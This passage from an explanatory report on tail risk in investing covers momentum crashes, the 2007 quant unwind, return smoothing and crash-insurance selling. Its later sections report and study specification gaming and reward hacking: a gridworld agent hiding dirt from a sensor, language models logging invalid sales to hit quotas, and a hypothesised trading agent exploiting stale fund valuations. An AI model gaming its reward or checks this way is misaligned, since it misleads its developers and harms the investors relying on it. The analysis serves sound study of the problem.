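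Daniel and Moskowitz also forecast the strategy's average return, which is low in volatile bear markets. They showed that sizing the position by forecast return divided by forecast variance, the rule already mentioned for carry trades, gives the highest Sharpe ratio. The table compares the methods from January 1934 to March 2013.

| Size of the momentum position | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.68 |
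| Divided by recent volatility | 1.04 |
| Divided by recent variance | 1.13 |
| Forecast return divided by variance, using only past data | 1.19 |
| Forecast return divided by variance, fitted to the whole sample | 1.20 |

The small gap between the last two rows suggests that hindsight contributed little. But the comparison starts after the crash of 1932, so it leaves out the hardest test. It also ignores trading costs, which would be higher for the forecasting version. Over the full sample, the version fitted to all the data sometimes held more than five times the fixed position, and it bet against momentum in 82 months.

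Momentum kept making money as the market fell before the strategy's crashes in 2001 and 2009, so the forecast danger of a volatile bear market shrank just before the losses arrived. An agent that keeps learning from recent rewards could also lower its estimate of the risk just before a crash.

Other researchers are more cautious about scaling. Grobys et al. cite an argument that it has look-ahead bias, and note that recovering from a momentum crash can take more than a decade. *Time-Varying Skewness and Momentum Crashes* finds that the lopsidedness of momentum returns also changes over time, so a rule based only on volatility can miss part of the risk.

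Scaling positions to a volatility target helps with momentum because volatility usually rises before the worst losses, which then continue for months. It would be disastrous for the example strategy, which crashes without warning. After a run of good months, its yearly volatility is about 3.5%, so a 12% target would call for a position of about 3.5 times the fund's capital. A 99% crash would then cost the fund more than three times its capital.

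### August 2007

Crowding means that many investors hold similar positions and have to sell to one another when they leave. Momentum can crash without it. Researchers first documented momentum in US shares in the 1990s, so a crowd of funds following their research can't have caused the momentum crash of 1932. But crowding can make a strategy crash even if nothing has happened to the companies it invests in.

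The best-known example came in the second week of August 2007, when hedge funds that picked shares with computer models suffered record losses. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far at some of the most consistently profitable funds. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, could not see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of a similar kind. Each day it gave share i the weight

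wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ) / N,

where Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day, Rₘ is the average return of all the shares and N is the number of shares. The strategy buys yesterday's losers and sells short yesterday's winners, so it profits if one-day price moves reverse. This is close to the opposite of momentum, but over a day instead of a year. The amounts bought and sold short are equal, which should protect the strategy from moves in the whole market.

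| Date in 2007 | Return with $2 of positions per $1 of capital | Return with $8 of positions per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

These moves were extraordinary for a strategy whose daily standard deviation in 2006 was 0.52%. But with the smaller positions, its return for the week was −0.43%, so weekly returns would show nothing unusual.

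An investor's loss depended on whether they could keep their positions. With $8 of positions per $1 of capital, $100 of capital on Monday evening would have shrunk to about $75 by Thursday evening. An investor who kept the same leverage would have had about $93 on Friday evening, while one who halved the positions on Thursday evening would have had about $84. Cutting risk made part of the loss permanent in this case, although it is normally prudent after a loss and a lender may insist on it.

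Under Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis, at least one large fund sold its share portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to meet losses on mortgage investments. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares it owned, and its purchases to close short positions pushed up the prices of shares it had bet against. Other funds with similar positions lost money and reduced those positions too, which moved prices further. When the selling ended, prices partly recovered.

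Several facts support this account. The main US share index rose on 7 and 8 August, so a general market fall can't explain the early losses. Losses were greatest among mid-sized companies, where such strategies were both profitable and practical for large funds. The sharp reversal on Friday is the best evidence, because bad news about the companies would probably have had a more lasting effect. All of this evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo called their conclusions tentative.

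In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) later refined the timing. They found signs of a brief unwind on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August, a day before the large losses in their first simulation. They also concluded that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew their capital, starting on 8 August.

### Measuring crowding before a crash

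Nobody can see every fund's positions, so researchers use indirect measures of crowding. Khandani and Lo simulated a strategy and looked at how much money similar funds managed, how profitable the strategy still was and how much borrowing it needed. By early 2007, the two groups of similar funds in their database managed more than $160 billion. The strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, had fallen from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. To earn as much as in 1998, a fund would have needed about $9 of positions per $1 of capital, up from $2.

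These figures show a strategy becoming more fragile, but would have been a poor guide to when it would crash. The required leverage was already 5.5 in 2003, fell to 3.0 in 2004 and rose to 7.8 in 2006. An investor who treated 5 as the danger level would have left four years too early. Khandani and Lo also chose and calculated these measures after the crash, and a single event can't establish that the measures predict crashes. They acknowledged that some researchers had warned of growing risk among hedge funds, but none had forecast when or how a shock would happen.

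Another sign of crowding is that funds with supposedly different methods lose money on the same days. Goldman Sachs can see this because it lends to hedge funds and handles their trades. According to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), Goldman's data show no day from the Covid crash to the end of 2025 when stock-picking, systematic and multi-strategy funds all fell by more than 0.8%. In 2026, all three did on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October.

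The October losses came as hedge funds sold shares linked to AI. Stock pickers lost 2.9% in the week to 15 October, and Goldman attributed most of the selling to funds closing positions they owned and less to new bets against the shares. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* reported that an index of funds designed to be independent of the market lost 2.48% over the month, its worst October on record. The S&P 500 lost only 0.87%. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses* describes losses followed by cuts in borrowing, the same sequence as in 2007 but on a much smaller scale.

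The case for a forced unwind is weaker than in 2007. Investors had become more doubtful about AI companies, and oil prices and the US elections were also unsettling markets. There also seems to have been no quick recovery. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds turn bearish on momentum stocks as AI selloff deepens* reports that funds went on to bet against momentum shares overall, for the first time since April 2025. Crowding probably made the losses more widespread, but funds may also have changed their minds about what the shares were worth.

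The joint losses in February and July came before the larger trouble in October, so they might have served as a warning. But stock pickers were still up 14.3% for the year in mid-October, and an investor who left in February could have missed much of that gain.

### Would machine-learning models pick the same shares?

Khandani and Lo argued that quantitative managers tend to make the same bets because they study the same historical data and find the same patterns, such as momentum, short-term reversals and the tendency of cheap shares to do well. Many managers also use the same commercial software to control risk.

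The argument applies at least as well to machine learning. Training a model to predict share returns from past prices favours patterns that are large and persistent, and momentum is one of the largest. A neural network and a set of decision trees may represent it differently and still both rank last year's winners highly, even if their developers have never heard of momentum.

Overlap of this kind would weaken diversification. If an investor divides money equally among n funds that each have volatility σ, and every pair of funds has correlation ρ, the portfolio's volatility is

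σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

A portfolio of 20 funds, each with 10% volatility, has a volatility of 2.2% if the funds are uncorrelated and 7.2% if their correlation is 0.5. An investor who estimates the correlation from calm months may underestimate it, because forced selling raises correlations just when diversification matters most.

The trading agents discussed earlier give mixed evidence of crowding into the same trades. Wang's results suggest that familiar factors can explain language models' profits, but not that the models held the same shares. Gencay's smaller searches converged on one family of strategies, which is more direct evidence of crowding, though only among copies of one model. Djomo Goimba's agents differed only in their random seeds, yet their results were so far apart that they must have traded quite differently.

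These results are compatible if convergence depends on the task. When an agent puts nearly everything into one of five stocks, its choice may be mostly random. A model that ranks thousands of shares averages out much of that randomness, so its portfolio is more likely to reflect patterns that other models also find.

To check for this, a researcher could train different kinds of model on the same shares and compare their rankings with each other and with the past year's returns. The researcher could then test the resulting portfolios on the spring of 2009, using only models trained on earlier data. If the portfolios all lost money on the same short positions, using several models would have offered little protection.

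## How do illiquid assets make measured risk too small?

A fund that holds shares or currencies can calculate its value every day from market prices, so losses like those of August 2007 show up at once. A fund that owns office buildings, private companies or loans often has to estimate its value from appraisals, models or the latest trade, because years may pass between sales of the same asset. These estimates tend to lag behind what a buyer would pay today, so the return the fund reports for a month is an average of that month's true return and earlier ones. The averaging spreads the loss from a crash over several reports, which makes risk look too small even when the record includes the crash.

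Even an honest and careful valuer can report changes in value late. *Unsmoothing Returns of Illiquid Funds* (Couts, Gonçalves and Rossi, 2024) models a fund that receives only noisy signals about the current value of its assets. If the latest signal is unreliable, the best estimate gives some weight to older information, so it reflects changes with a delay.

### A weighted average of true returns

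Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004) introduced the standard model for hedge funds. If Rₜ is the true return in month t, the reported return is

R°ₜ = θ₀Rₜ + θ₁Rₜ₋₁ + … + θₖRₜ₋ₖ,

where each weight θ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. Every gain or loss therefore gets reported in full eventually, and the average return is unaffected. If the true returns are independent and have variance σ², the variance of the reported returns is

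Var(R°) = (θ₀² + θ₁² + … + θₖ²) × σ².

The squared weights add up to less than 1 unless a single month has all the weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.38, and its square root is about 0.62. Measured volatility is therefore about 62% of true volatility, which overstates the Sharpe ratio by a factor of 1/0.62, or about 1.6. A fund with a true ratio of 0.5 would report 0.81.

Other measures of risk shrink too. A true loss of 30% in one month is reported as losses of 15%, 9% and 6% over three months, which halves the worst monthly loss. Skewness falls to about 68% of its true value. The fund's beta, if measured against the market's return in the same month, is half the true figure. The maximum drawdown shrinks much less, because the three reported losses still compound to about 27%.

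Smoothing also leaves a trace, because successive reported returns resemble each other. The correlation between a fund's return and its own earlier returns is called autocorrelation. In this example it is 0.55 at one month and 0.26 at two. Since the weights add up to 1, the overstatement of the Sharpe ratio can be written in terms of these correlations:

overstatement = √(1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ)).

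An analyst can therefore estimate the error without knowing the weights, provided the true returns are not themselves autocorrelated. Using yearly returns would reduce the overstatement in the example to about 4%, because most losses are reported in the year they happen, but it would leave only one observation a year.

### Which funds are affected, and how to undo it

Getmansky and colleagues found an average autocorrelation of 0.12 in monthly hedge fund returns. Couts and colleagues give later figures by type of fund, for 1995 to 2017, and the table shows six of their ten types. The last column is calculated with the formula above, on the assumption that the delay lasts no more than a month.

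| Type of fund | Average autocorrelation | Return divided by volatility, as reported | Implied overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative value | 0.29 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Event driven | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| Emerging markets | 0.18 | 0.19 | 1.17 |
| Long-short shares | 0.10 | 0.23 | 1.10 |
| Global macro | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| Futures traders (CTAs) | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Smoothing is weakest in funds that trade liquid futures. Relative value and event-driven funds have the highest autocorrelation and the best reported performance, but smoothing explains only part of that performance. Dividing the relative value funds' performance figure by 1.26 to correct for smoothing still leaves 0.32, about twice the figure for futures traders.

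To recover the true returns, an analyst first estimates the weights from the pattern of autocorrelation, and then solves the model for the current month. With two months of delay, this gives

Rₜ = (R°ₜ − θ₁Rₜ₋₁ − θ₂Rₜ₋₂) / θ₀.

If a fund in the example reports −5%, −3% and −2% after a flat period, the first true return is −5% / 0.5, or −10%. The second is (−3% + 0.3 × 10%) / 0.5, or zero, and the third is also zero. For property, analysts more often use David Geltner's version, in which the weights shrink steadily over an unlimited number of past periods.

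Couts and colleagues found that both methods leave some smoothing in the part of the return that similar funds share. After correction, the returns of individual funds had almost no autocorrelation, but the average return of a group of similar funds still had a good deal. They attribute this to the methods using the same weights for news about a whole asset class and news about one fund's assets, although the two can reach valuations at different speeds. The remaining smoothing matters because diversification can't remove shared risk.

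The paper's new method estimates separate weights for the fund and for its group. For private commercial property funds, it raised the average beta to the listed property market from 0.07 to 0.34 and cut alpha from 4.3% a year to 1.6%, so most of the apparent skill was measurement error. For hedge funds, the old and new methods lowered the Sharpe ratio by about the same amount, so the old, simpler method may be enough for an investor who looks only at that ratio.

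### Honest delay and hidden losses

The same weights can result from cautious valuation or from a manager trying to make the fund look safe, so autocorrelation alone can't prove deception. Bollen and Krepely (2006), in *A screen for fraudulent return smoothing in the hedge fund industry*, looked for a more specific pattern. They argued that dishonest managers have a stronger reason to delay reporting losses than gains, because losses can make investors leave.

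One example is the currency options desk of National Australia Bank, which in January 2004 announced losses of A$360 million. The desk's traders had entered false transactions to meet profit targets tied to their pay. In each of five months, they reported a profit when they had made a loss. They under-reported profits only when they needed to offset an earlier overstatement. In October 2002, for instance, they earned about A$8.9 million and reported about A$1 million.

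If a manager delays only losses, reported returns should persist more after bad months than after good ones. The test therefore estimates the link between one month's return and the next separately for good and bad months. Months are classified by how the markets the fund appears to invest in performed, because the fund's own reported returns may be false.

In simulations, the test wrongly flagged about 2% of honest funds. It caught about 80% of dishonest ones with ten years of data, but only about a third with three years. Applied to 3,689 real funds, it flagged 178, or 4.8%. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, so perhaps half of the flags were false alarms. It flagged 0.9% of ordinary mutual funds, whose managers have much less discretion over valuations. It also flagged 5 of 18 funds that the SEC had pursued for fraud. The test is therefore a reasonable way to choose funds for inspection,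 but passing it is weak evidence that a fund is honest.

Funds with volatile investor cash flows were more likely to be flagged, which fits the idea that managers smooth returns to keep investors. The published version, *Conditional Return Smoothing in the Hedge Fund Industry* (Bollen and Pool, 2008), calls the pattern a leading indicator of fraud. However, illiquidity could produce some of the same pattern if trading dries up when prices fall and funds start to value assets with models instead of market prices.

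Bollen and Pool's next test has been more disputed. *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?* (2009) found far more small monthly gains than small losses across hedge funds. This jump at zero disappeared in the three months before an audit and when the researchers used two-month returns, which suggests that managers had reported small losses as small gains and later reversed the overstatements.

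Jorion and Schwarz point out in *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?* that performance fees can create a kink without any deceit. If a manager takes 20% of profits, a 1% gain becomes 0.8% for investors while a 1% loss stays at 1%, so gains bunch closer to zero. Once they added the fees back, funds that buy and short shares had no kink. Less liquid types of fund still had a kink, though a smaller one, which Jorion and Schwarz attribute mostly to the assets those funds hold.

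Regulatory data on Australian pension funds show another innocent cause of the kink. Chan (2021), in *Discontinuities in Returns*, separated income, such as dividends, from changes in asset values. The kink came entirely from income, which tended to be higher when values had fallen and so pushed some small losses above zero. Chan also found a kink in the returns of listed US shares, where no manager sets the price. These results make the kink weak evidence of misreporting. But fees and dividends don't obviously explain why it would vanish before an audit, so some managers may still have been misreporting returns.

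Most smoothing probably comes from illiquidity rather than deliberate manipulation. Cassar and Gerakos, in *Hedge Funds*, compared the two explanations more directly by examining how funds price their positions. Couts and colleagues report that the study found that illiquidity was the main cause. The motive makes little difference to an investor measuring risk, since the same correction applies either way.

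### Private credit in 2026

Private credit funds lend to companies outside the bond market and mostly set the value of those loans themselves. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Private credit roundup*, described a gap between the values private funds reported for their assets and the prices investors might have to accept to exit immediately. The S&P BDC Index, which tracks listed funds that lend to private companies, fell 21.4% in the year to early August 2026, according to Kelly (2026), in *Sharp discounts for private credit funds*. DiMauro (2026), in *The worry hanging over private credit*, reported in October that investors had accused some of Wall Street's biggest firms of inflating their valuations.

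The listed funds' share prices show that investors had become much more pessimistic about this kind of lending, and an allocator that used only private funds' reported volatility could miss that. This evidence does not establish how far the stated values were wrong, because a seller in a hurry may have to accept less than a loan is worth, and a fund's borrowing makes its share price fall further than the value of its loans.

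Stale values also shift losses between investors. Suppose a fund worth $100 loses 30% but has so far reported only half of the loss, so its reported value is $85. If investors with half of the shares withdraw at that value, they take out $42.50. The remaining investors are left with $27.50 of assets instead of $35, so they lose 45% instead of 30%. Because those who stay absorb part of the losses of those who leave, every investor has a reason to leave first.

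### What an optimiser does with smoothed returns

Suppose an optimiser divides money between listed shares and a private fund to maximise the Sharpe ratio. Both have an expected excess return of 6% a year and a true volatility of 15%, and their true correlation is 0.6. Each return the private fund reports is a weighted average of its true returns in the current period and the two before it, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This smoothing lowers both the fund's measured volatility and its measured correlation with shares.

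| | Reported data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Private fund's volatility | 9.2% | 15.0% |
| Correlation with shares | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Money placed in the private fund | 90% | 50% |
| Volatility the optimiser calculates | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| True volatility of the portfolio | 14.4% | 13.4% |

The two investments are equally good, but the optimiser puts nine-tenths of the money in the one with late prices. Even if the private fund's expected return were only 5%, the optimiser would allocate it 80% of the money using reported data and 32% using corrected data. Portfolio Optimizer's *Combating Volatility Laundering* describes the same bias toward smoothed assets.

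The loss of diversification in the table is fairly small, and leverage is the larger danger. An investor who wanted 10% volatility and used the reported figures would invest $109 for every $100 of capital, and the true volatility would be about 16%. With corrected data, the investor would invest only $75.

An RL agent rewarded for its Sharpe ratio on the same reported returns would have the same incentive, but this is inferred from the arithmetic, not from experiments. The agents discussed earlier traded shares, funds, options and other assets with frequent market prices, so their results can't confirm it.

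Such an agent could also learn to exploit the delay. If its simulator lets it trade at stated values, it can sell after the first reported loss and avoid the losses that haven't been reported yet. In the earlier example of a 10% fall, it would escape half the loss. In a crisis, a real fund might refuse the withdrawal, so the backtest could understate the agent's losses.

### When an investor can ignore price moves

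Some investors defend smooth valuations because a holder who won't sell for 20 years has little reason to care about this month's price. Farrelly (2023), in *Crockpot*, sees good arguments that listed markets swing far more than economic fundamentals justify. If such swings reverse, an appraisal that ignores them may be closer to the asset's long-run value than a market price is. But Farrelly still thinks Australian industry pension funds are effectively cheating when they compare performance using out-of-date valuations of unlisted assets.

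The defence works only for temporary price falls. If a borrower defaults or an office building permanently loses its tenants, a patient holder loses as much as anyone else but learns of it later. The defence also requires that the holder can wait. Australian pension savers can move to another fund at negligible cost, as Chan notes, so a fund with long-term goals may still have to pay members who leave at today's stated value.

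An investor who can wait could judge listed and private assets over the same long periods, such as five years. Temporary swings in listed prices would then largely cancel out, and appraisers would have time to recognise most lasting losses on private assets.

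## When is collecting a premium for crash risk specification gaming?

An investor who can wait out a crash is well placed to sell insurance against one. Selling it deliberately, at a good price and in amounts the investor can afford to lose, is an ordinary business. It becomes a problem when a trading system sells the insurance only because that raises its score, and the investor would not have agreed to the risk. The trades may look identical, so distinguishing the two cases depends on the price, the size of the position and what the investor wanted.

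### Why someone has to sell it

A pension fund that can't tolerate a 30% fall in shares can buy puts only if another investor sells them, and the seller wants to be paid for taking on the risk of that loss.

Ordinary shareholders also earn a return for bearing crash risk. In *Risk Premia*, Lempérière, Deremble and colleagues (2014) sorted the daily excess returns of US shares since 1928 by absolute size and added them up from smallest to largest. The largest 5% of moves wiped out half of the gains from the other 95%. Earning a premium for crash risk therefore can't be specification gaming in itself, or buying an index fund would be too.

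### How much sellers have earned

The variance risk premium is the average amount by which the volatility priced into options exceeds the volatility that follows. Swedroe, in *Volatility Risk Endures*, puts it at about 4 percentage points for US shares. For the ten largest stocks, the asset manager Stone Ridge found a premium of 4.3 points in 1996 to 1999, 3.9 in 2000 to 2009 and 4.1 in 2010 to 2012, so it persisted through a decade with two severe bear markets.

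The Cboe S&P 500 PutWrite Index tracks what a cautious seller could have earned by selling one-month puts with strikes at the S&P 500's current level and holding enough cash to pay for the shares in full. Lo's simulated fund, by contrast, sold as many puts as its margin allowed. According to a 2019 study by the economist Oleg Bondarenko, the PutWrite Index returned about 9.5% a year from mid-1986 to 2018, a period that includes the crash of October 1987, compared with 9.8% for the S&P 500. Its standard deviation was about 10%, compared with 15%, and its largest drawdown was about 33%, compared with 51%.

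Lempérière and colleagues looked for a general relation between crash risk and reward in shares, bonds, currencies and options. They measured skewness by sorting returns by size, as they had for US shares, because a few extreme months can dominate the standard formula. Most strategies lay close to the line

Sharpe ratio ≈ 1/3 − skewness/4,

so strategies with more negative skewness had higher Sharpe ratios. Volatility explained much less. A follow-up, *Trends and Risk Premia* (2017), found a similar line for hedged option portfolios.

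The most skewed strategy was selling variance swaps, contracts in which the seller receives the square of the volatility priced into options and pays the square of the volatility that follows. The table shows the results from 1996 to early 2014, and its last column gives the ratio that the line implies.

| Variance sold on | Sharpe ratio | Skewness | Ratio implied by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.47 | −4.64 | 1.49 |
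| DAX (German shares) | 0.79 | −5.53 | 1.72 |
| Crude oil | 0.74 | −5.28 | 1.65 |
| Gold | 0.71 | −4.79 | 1.53 |
| Euro against dollar | 0.88 | −5.32 | 1.66 |
| Pound against dollar | 0.38 | −5.01 | 1.59 |
| All six | 1.26 | −4.61 | 1.49 |

Lempérière and colleagues suggest that a strategy well below the line takes too much tail risk for its return. Only the S&P 500 contract met that standard on its own, though all six combined came within the margin of error. The line describes what markets have paid, which may differ from what an investor should accept.

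High returns can also come from sources other than crash risk. Trend following, which buys what has been rising and sells what has been falling across many futures markets, had positive skewness and a positive Sharpe ratio. So a developer can't assume that a high Sharpe ratio means hidden crash risk.

### Do sellers earn enough?

The best-known dispute about the premium began with *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?* (2012), a research survey by Antti Ilmanen of the investment firm AQR. Ilmanen concluded that selling financial insurance had earned positive long-run returns in a wide range of markets, and that buying it had done poorly. Nassim Taleb, who favoured buying options and was affiliated with the fund manager Universa, attacked the conclusion in a 2013 comment in the same journal.

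Taleb's main objection was that a few decades of data can't show that selling insurance against extreme events is profitable. Ilmanen's analysis left out the crash of 1987. By Taleb's calculation, an option 20 standard deviations from the current price pays 230,000 times its daily cost if a move of that size occurs, and selling such options could be called safe only after more than 2,000 years without a crash like 1987. Taleb also argued that bank lending is a form of selling insurance, and that the losses of 2008, which the International Monetary Fund put at over $5 trillion, would cancel every gain ever made from selling it.

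An option seller can be ruined even if the market never reaches the strike. If the volatility priced into options quadruples, an option with a strike 15 standard deviations away becomes about 3,300 times as expensive, and a seller who can't meet the margin call has to buy it back at that price. Taleb gives the example of the speculator Victor Niederhoffer, whose fund went bust on options that expired worthless a few weeks later.

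Another objection is that researchers measure the premium in volatility points, while a variance swap pays on squared volatility. A premium of 4 volatility points can therefore overstate what someone who sold variance earned. Suppose a buyer pays for 10% volatility in each of two periods and gets 4% in one and 15% in the other. The buyer makes money, because the average of 4² and 15² is 120.5 and the buyer paid for 100. Yet the average volatility is 9.5%, so the buyer seems to have overpaid by half a point.

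Ilmanen replied that the survey had recommended nothing. It had found that sellers earn positive long-run returns but suffer sharp losses in bad times, and he said Taleb had ignored the second finding, which is the best reason to buy options. He also thought Taleb was treating plausible speculation as near-certain.

They disagreed less than the tone suggests. Taleb accepted that options with strikes near the current price are "patently expensive" and said he had sold them. The dispute is mostly about options that pay only in extreme events, and no existing record is long enough to settle it.

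For less extreme options, later evidence supports Ilmanen up to a point. In *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025) studied S&P 500 options from August 1987 to 2022, a period that includes the 1987 crash. They removed the part of the return that came from exposure to the share market and divided the rest by its volatility. For buyers of puts with strikes 5% below the market, this ratio was −0.6 up to May 2012 and 0.09 afterwards. Sellers still earn a premium, but no more than they could earn from the same market exposure through shares. Most of the change came before the Covid crash, so that crash doesn't explain it.

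Dew-Becker and Giglio think the premium was high because few investors could sell options easily, which left dealers holding the risk. As more investors became able to sell, the price fell. Harbourfront Technologies' *Is the VRP Still the Same Risk Premium?* (2026) describes an update of the study, with data to 2025, that reaches the same conclusion. An agent trained mainly on option prices from before 2012 could therefore learn to collect a premium that has since mostly disappeared, while the crash risk remains.

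### Two failures

Credit Suisse's exchange-traded note XIV let ordinary investors bet against volatility by delivering, each day, the opposite of the return on VIX futures. It nearly tripled in value in 2017. On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell by 4.1%, the VIX rose from about 17 to 37, and XIV lost 96% of its value. Credit Suisse closed the note later that month.

The product's design made the loss worse. Suppose a fund has $100 of capital and has sold $100 of futures. If the futures rise by 30%, the fund has $70 left and owes futures worth $130. To start the next day with a short position equal to its capital, it must buy back $60 of futures. Several large products had to do this at about the same time in a small market, and their buying pushed prices up further.

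Credit Suisse had warned in the prospectus that the note's long-term expected value was zero and that anyone who held it for long would probably lose all or much of their money. Despite this warning, investors later sued, alleging that the bank had hidden how its own hedging could cause a collapse.

Clients of the Structured Alpha funds had much more reason to feel deceived. Allianz Global Investors US, part of the German insurer Allianz, managed about $11 billion in these funds for pension schemes and other institutions at the end of 2019. The funds sold options to earn premiums, and the managers told clients that they also bought options to protect against a crash. According to the SEC, the managers bought cheaper protection that would pay out only after a larger fall than they had described.

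They also altered the reports that would have revealed the risk. In one stress test they deleted a digit to change a loss of 42.15% to 4.15%, and they changed a real one-day loss from 18.26% to 9.26%. Investors lost more than $5 billion in the crash of early 2020. The firm pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2022, and Allianz agreed to pay investors more than $5 billion.

### A formal definition

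Researchers in AI safety have tried to say exactly when a score can mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the score used in training a proxy and compare it with the true objective. Let J₁(π) be the expected proxy score of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected score on the true objective. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

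J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while making the true result worse. In one of the paper's examples, a robot should clean three equally important rooms but is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer to have the other two cleaned.

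An investor with logarithmic utility cares about the expected logarithm of wealth, and therefore about long-run compound growth. Suppose a strategy earns an excess return of 0.45% in 99% of months and loses 40% in the other 1%, with an interest rate of zero. An agent whose reward is its expected profit will invest as much as it can. The table shows the monthly results of investing different shares of the investor's capital.

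| Share of capital invested | Expected profit | Expected log growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.005% | 0.004% |
| 25% | 0.011% | 0.006% |
| 50% | 0.023% | −0.001% |
| 100% | 0.046% | −0.066% |

Raising the share of wealth invested from 25% to 100% quadruples expected profit but turns growth negative, so that wealth would shrink by about 0.8% a year in the long run. Profit is therefore a hackable proxy for this investor, even if the agent accounts for the crash and has its probability right.

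A premium of 0.40% in ordinary months would be actuarially fair, meaning that it would just cover the average loss. To break even on growth with everything invested, the investor needs a premium x that satisfies

0.99 × ln(1 + x) + 0.01 × ln(0.6) = 0,

which gives about 0.52%. Between 0.40% and 0.52%, the strategy is profitable on average but shrinks the wealth of an investor who puts everything into it. A smaller position can still be worthwhile, as the table shows, and about a quarter of the investor's capital is the best amount at 0.45%. The same trade can therefore be sound investing at one size and harmful at another.

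Hackability alone is not a good reason to reject a reward, because nearly every useful reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if an agent may choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or if either the proxy or the true objective is constant. If the premium in the example were 0.60%, profit would still be hackable, because the agent would invest 100% when the investor's best amount is about 81%. But this would hardly matter, since growth would be 0.081% a month instead of 0.088%.

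*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the earlier definition too restrictive and argues that a definition needs a threshold for the true reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets it out, a proxy that normally tracks the true objective is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on that objective than a chosen reference policy. If the reference is a cautious 10% position, the profit-maximising agent counts as hacking at a premium of 0.45%, where it does worse than the reference, but not at 0.60%, where it does better. This definition fits ordinary judgement better, but the answer now depends on who chooses the reference.

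### Telling gaming from sound investing

The definitions don't specify whose objective counts. A client who puts 2% of a diversified portfolio into selling puts can bear to lose the whole amount. A retiree who puts in all their savings has a different objective, and so does a manager who earns a share of the profits. Developers should therefore judge an agent by the objective of the person whose money is at risk, taking into account that person's other investments.

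That person also needs to know about the exposure. Structured Alpha clearly fails this test, since its clients had agreed to a strategy with protection that they didn't get. XIV's general risk was public, so an investor who understood it and bought a small amount was simply making a bet. But an automated allocator that bought XIV for its 2017 returns could still have gamed its owner's objective, because a prospectus warning doesn't affect an agent whose reward doesn't account for it.

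An investor can accept a disclosed risk and still be underpaid for it. A reward based on the Sharpe ratio, for instance, can favour selling crash insurance even at a fair price. The investor should judge the premium on current prices and against their break-even point, and should assume that losses could exceed the worst on record.

Finally, it matters who bears the loss. Sellers who risk their own capital have a reason to demand an adequate premium. Managers who share in gains but not losses have less reason to do so. If losses fall on the public, even an informed agreement between manager and client isn't enough to justify the risk.

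By these standards, the agent that Wang and colleagues trained to manage short S&P 500 straddles is not gaming its specification by selling volatility, because the researchers chose that exposure and disclose its tail risk. The same agent would not suit a customer who asked for a safe place for savings.

### Can an optimiser game a rule it merely follows?

Researchers generally define specification gaming without reference to the system's intent, although some people object that the word "gaming" implies it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) requires only that an action scores highly and that the developers or users didn't intend it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, says that machine-learning methods "often give you what you asked for but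 not what you wanted". If a system maximises profit because its developer rewarded profit, it has done what it was told and the developer is at fault, but its behaviour can still be specification gaming.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) shows specification gaming in a very simple system. An agent could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and its reward came from a sensor that couldn't detect dirt under rugs. The agent scored 23 without delivering any dirt to the bin. A second agent, trained with a penalty for hiding or abandoning dirt and with demonstrations of honest cleaning, also scored 23 but delivered two of the four pieces. The score alone wasn't enough to tell the agents apart, just as a crash-free record isn't enough to tell skill from the sale of crash insurance. Osei used a single fixed layout,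 so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

The objection is weaker for language models, which can often work out what a user wants. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings, including one in which a sales agent could reach its quota by recording invalid sales. All the leading models they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with more RL training for reasoning did so 32% to 170% more often. Explicit instructions not to exploit the task reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. None of the settings involved selling crash risk, so the results don't show that a model would knowingly do that.

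The objection raises a real difficulty. Calling a strategy unintended assumes that the investor intended something else, but many investors have never decided how large a loss they would accept for a given return. If they ask for the highest profit and get a strategy that sells crash insurance, it is hard to say afterwards whether the agent gamed the request or fulfilled it. A developer can avoid much of this ambiguity by writing down, before training starts, the largest acceptable loss and the premium the investor would need for risking it.

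## Does training against tail losses remove the problem?

A developer who has written down the largest acceptable loss can try to train the agent to stay within it by making the agent's reward depend on its worst results. This can work if the agent encounters crashes in training and the reward accounts for their size. It fails if the training data contain no crash and the agent has no other way to learn that one is possible.

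### Why a VaR limit can make crashes worse

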